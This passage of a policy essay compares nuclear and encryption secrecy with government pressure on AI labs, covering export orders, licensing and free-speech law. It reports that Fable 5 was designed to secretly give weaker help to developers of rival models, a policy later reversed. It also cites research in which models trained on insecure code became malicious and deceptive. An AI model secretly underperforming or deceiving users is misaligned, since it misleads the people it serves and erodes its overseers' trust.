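An attack of the middle kind is therefore a major theoretical advance, but it may be far too slow to use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reached a similar view of Anthropic's result in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing data. It expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new ciphers. On 3 December NIST said it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

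The panel dated its assessment November, and Anthropic published on the last day of that month, so the panel had almost certainly seen the work beforehand. It is less clear which officials Anthropic told in advance. The promises it published in June cover jailbreaks and misuse but do not mention mathematical discoveries. It was sensible to have independent experts ready with a public verdict on an alarming result, because users could learn at the same time what the attack did and whether they were in danger.

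In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch to post-quantum encryption because of other, unpublished findings about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said these findings were separate from Anthropic's papers, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

It is unclear who made the discoveries and who decided to withhold them. If private researchers made them and chose to withhold them, they used the same freedom as the fission physicists of 1940. If officials ordered private researchers not to disclose them, the order would be a prior restraint of the kind the NSA never managed to impose on Martin Hellman. In either case, banks and hospitals can act on the warning, but without the details they cannot judge for themselves how quickly they need to act.

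## How far the nuclear and encryption precedents apply to AI companies

Anthropic's papers on encryption raised much the same problem as Martin Hellman's did in 1977, because officials still cannot recall mathematics once researchers publish it. A trained AI model is harder to compare with the older cases, because a company sells it to the public while keeping the valuable part on its own computers.

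### Cautions about the bomb

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) studied the Manhattan Project for lessons about AI and other new technologies in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. He describes the project's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warns readers not to use it as a map. States built the bomb as a weapon during a world war, whereas AI has many other uses and companies may develop most of it. Ord also advises against relying on one case and suggests studying others, such as radar, the space race and the sequencing of the human genome.

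Ord's most useful finding for AI labs is that even a lab as secure as Los Alamos should expect rivals close behind it. He estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British bomb projects between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Soviet spies sent home about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate, and probably sped up their country's program by a year or two. Ord concludes that an AI lab therefore cannot leave safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system.

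Efforts at secrecy could even reveal sensitive information. The first edition of the American government's official history, published in 1945, mentioned reactor poisoning, in which waste products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised that the problem was important.

Openness sometimes did less harm than people feared. Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed. This weakens the argument that keeping Enrico Fermi's figure for carbon unpublished held the German project back.

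Hatz found scholars divided over secrecy. Grace saw limited or ambiguous success in Leo Szilard's secrecy campaign, Ord stressed the spying on the Manhattan Project, and Zaidi and Dafoe thought secrecy could be harmful in itself. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. A few laboratories may be able to withhold one result for a year, even if a project with 125,000 workers cannot keep its main ideas from a determined rival.

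In her review, Hatz defends the nuclear comparison against critics who say nuclear technology and AI are too different. Scholars can use the comparison to borrow concepts, learn what would fail and get bold proposals considered, none of which requires a close resemblance. But a company deciding whether to refuse a government's demand wants to predict what will happen next, and the differences matter a great deal for that.

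### Who pays and who buys

The American government paid for the whole Manhattan Project, which in 1944 cost about 0.4 per cent of national output, and funded most academic cryptography in the 1970s. It could therefore have stopped work in both fields by withholding money. AI labs get most of their money from investors and customers, so Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon agreement. In this respect labs have more autonomy than the physicists or cryptographers had. But a company that depends on sales is vulnerable to a government order that stops them, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

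The atomic bomb had only one buyer, the government. Encryption had few buyers in 1977 but millions by 1999, when internet commerce gave encryption's defenders powerful allies. A mass market similarly helps AI labs by giving them income and customers who may complain or sue on their behalf.

It also makes a clumsy restriction more damaging, as when the June order against foreign users cut off everyone's access. Graylin and Rosenwasser, two policy analysts, note that the order was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. They argue that such controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, and that the United States could regulate it at home without stifling competition.

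### Papers, uranium and files

Cryptographers could defeat an attempt to suppress their work by publishing it. An AI lab can do this with a research finding but not with its best model, because it would lose both its protections and its business if it published the weights. Since the lab has to guard the weights, officials can reach the model through a single company, which puts the state in a stronger position than it had with cryptographers.

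Nuclear weapons also depended on a scarce material. The first uranium bomb design needed about ten tonnes of natural uranium per bomb, and the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes. By the end of the war America and Britain controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, though Ord points out that low-grade ore is too common for such control to last.

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, and some scholars in Hatz's review want governments to control them in much the same way. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controls on them do little about a model that someone has already released or stolen.

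A government worried about rivals therefore has good reason to step in before a release and to take an interest in a lab's security. Copying also weakens a lab's leverage over a government customer. For example, Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it.

### A product that keeps changing

An AI company can alter the models it runs on its own computers at any time, whereas bombs and Clipper chips did not change after delivery.

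When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its documentation said the model would deliberately give weaker help to people developing competing advanced language models, without telling them when it did so. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It later reversed the policy and said Fable would pass such requests to an older model and inform the user. Ben Thompson argued in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in his technology newsletter Stratechery, that the original policy had confirmed some of the worst fears about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

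He has a point. Officials had said they feared hidden changes, and Anthropic announced one within four months of the Pentagon's ultimatum. But Anthropic did disclose the measure, which applied to a service on computers the company controlled, not to a copy the Pentagon had installed.

Frequent updates also give a lab leverage, because a government customer soon needs the next model. That need also means the government has to keep trusting the lab. If it doesn't, it may look for another supplier or try to control the lab.

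### Thompson's argument that labs must yield

Thompson had already argued in March that a clash was unavoidable. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* sets out a case that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may become powerful enough to rival the American military. Thompson took this from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
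2. No state tolerates an independent power of that kind in private hands. Thompson thinks international law depends on who can enforce it, and he applies the same reasoning to a company that defies its own government.
3. Anthropic must therefore accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president. Otherwise the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

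Thompson conceded that current models did not yet rival the military, and he did not want Anthropic destroyed. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argued that elected leaders, not executives, should regulate the armed forces. Thompson agreed, but he distinguished Luckey's claim about who ought to decide from his own argument, which was about what "the ones with guns" would tolerate.

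The podcast host Wiblin (2026) replied later that month that Thompson had slipped from predicting the government's behaviour to excusing it. People can expect a powerful institution to act unlawfully and still object when it does. He also doubted that fear of private power explained what the Pentagon had done. A government with that fear would have made rules for the whole industry, guarded against theft by China, asked Congress for new laws and tried to keep AI researchers on its side. Instead, the government had punished one company over a contract while doing business with that company's competitors.

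Wiblin accepted that the Pentagon might reasonably end the contract and buy elsewhere. He told Luckey that a democracy leaves people free to refuse work they oppose. He also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans who backed AI companies' limits on what the armed forces do with their products outnumbered those who wanted no such limits by almost two to one. The poll is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic was defying the public, but it does not give a company authority over policy.

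### Testing the premises

Thompson's first premise is plausible as a forecast, but it assumes that a company holds whatever power its models have. The physicists of 1945 understood the most powerful weapon in the world but could not get a petition to the president. Anthropic had a model that officials considered dangerous, and a letter was enough to take it off the market. A lab would rival the state only if it could use its models to resist such an order, and nothing in the dispute suggests that Anthropic could or would.

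The nuclear cases partly support the second premise. The Army took over the fission project in 1942, and the 1946 law gave the government a monopoly over fissionable material. But from 1954, companies could enter the nuclear power business under government rules. Encryption counts against the premise more clearly. The government classed it as a munition for decades, then let companies sell it to most customers worldwide.

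The record better fits a weaker premise, that governments will become more involved as AI grows more important to the military and the economy. Barnett and Scher (2025) expected this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, which gives them a reason to see the present arrangements as unstable, but events since June have supported their expectation. The government has limited a launch by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, and six companies have accepted its voluntary commitments. Wiblin's observation that the government was singling out one company was accurate in March but is less so now.

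The conclusion has proved least accurate. Nine months later, Anthropic has kept its two limits and is still in business, with Amodei in charge. It lost the Pentagon as a customer and made security concessions to get its models back on sale. Apple's dispute with the FBI also ended without Apple giving in or being ruined.

Thompson can reply, as he wrote in June, that if Mythos was not powerful enough to justify drastic action, the next model would be, or the one after that. He may be right, but a lab cannot use a forecast without a date to decide which demands to refuse this year. His two options also leave out licensing by law, a common way for states to deal with dangerous private industries. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework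 for deciding when to use it.

### Could AI research be born secret?

Congress could try to supply that framework by copying the atomic secrecy law and making certain AI research born secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts would treat such a law and a licensing system for models. Mark and Scher consider both policies sound, which makes their account of the legal obstacles more convincing.

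The executive branch has no general power to classify private AI research. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI raises such questions.

A new statute would solve that problem but not the constitutional one. An order that stopped a researcher from publishing would be a prior restraint. Under the test that a 2025 paper takes from the Pentagon Papers case, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The *Progressive* case concerned a hydrogen bomb, whose effects nobody disputed. The paper found no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. Officials can now point to models with serious hacking skills, but they would still have to show that a particular publication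 would cause the damage.

The law's scope would also be hard to define. Restricted Data covers a fairly narrow subject, but the methods behind a powerful language model overlap with ordinary computer science, which universities teach worldwide. A law broad enough to cover the next important idea would probably make much harmless teaching and research secret. Officials could more easily restrict people who accept secrecy in exchange for government money or a clearance.

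### Code, weights and answers

The Bernstein and Junger rulings treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university. They doubt that it protects the weights, which can be trillions of numbers that control what a machine does and that nobody discusses one by one. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which the Ninth Circuit's ruling did not cover.

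An article in Lawfare argues that model weights work only as instructions to machines. EFF, which supported Bernstein, maintains that code is speech and that export controls on language models threaten free expression.

The view that weights are a working product seems stronger for a company that sells access to a model it keeps secret, because the company does not use the weights to communicate anything. It is weaker for a researcher who publishes a small altered model so that colleagues can study its behavior. A court could protect the researcher's release without protecting every file of weights.

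Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is a separate question. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them as the speech of the person using the tool, partly because the First Amendment also covers the right to receive information. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for protecting AI output, but quotes one of the first judges to consider the question, who was not persuaded that "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

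### Could the government license models?

Licensing is easier to defend in court than secrecy. If weights are not speech, the First Amendment barely limits the government's power to require a licence to release them. If they are speech, Mark and Scher say a licensing system can still be constitutional if it has clear standards and the safeguards that the export rules lacked in Bernstein's case, such as prompt decisions and access to a judge.

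A court would decide how strictly to examine the safety tests based on what it thought they controlled. If they measured dangerous conduct regardless of the model's opinions, the government would need to show that they were substantially linked to an important public interest. If they controlled what the model could say, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

Even the stricter standard allows some action against future harm. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving listed terrorist groups training in peaceful conflict resolution, although the government had not shown that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think that courts could similarly uphold a rule against AI help with biological weapons, but that some judges might find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

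The Defense Production Act would be a poor basis for licensing. Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market, and its rules against hoarding scarce materials hardly fit an AI model that its owner can copy at will.

Slow rulemaking is another obstacle. A major regulation can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment and another 90 days in a second review. After those seven or eight months, a lab may have already replaced the model that prompted the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this procedure. But companies and their critics also use public comment to find out what officials intend and point out mistakes, so an exemption would remove some protection against arbitrary decisions.

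The June export order lacked such safeguards too, so it would have been hard to defend if a court had treated the models as speech. Harvard Law Review identifies another possible defence, an exception in the export rules for software that is already widely available. The government could struggle to justify the order for Fable 5, because if using the model counts as receiving the software, the public already had it, and if it doesn't, there may have been no export. The argument would not work for Mythos 5, which only a small group could use.

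### Is removing a safeguard like building a backdoor?

*From Clipper Chips to Claude*, by three lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, says the same engineering argument applies to the Clipper chip, Apple and Claude: changing a safety feature for one powerful user creates weaknesses that affect everyone.

This holds when the government demands a change to the model itself. If a lab trained a version without refusals for the Pentagon, a thief who copied the weights could use it for anything, much as a criminal could have misused the software the FBI wanted from Apple. Training can also have unintended effects. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code, and the models sometimes became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. If a lab made such a change to a model that all its customers shared, they would all be exposed.

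The risk is smaller when the government has its own copy of the model on a separate network. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the Pentagon's request, but it can do that on classified systems without changing the public version of Gemini.

The comparison fails for the two limits at the centre of Anthropic's dispute, because they existed only in its contract. Deleting them would not have changed the model's weights or made other customers' data easier to steal. The people at risk were those the military might watch or attack, and a usage limit protects them only if the military obeys it.

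Cryptographers could settle much of the Clipper argument by experiment, as Matt Blaze did when he forged the chip's access field. Engineers can likewise measure how often a model picks the wrong target, which bears on Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons. But no test of Claude can show whether the government should be allowed to combine records it has purchased on millions of Americans. That is a policy choice, so Anthropic has to defend its position with arguments about law, privacy and its right to refuse a sale.
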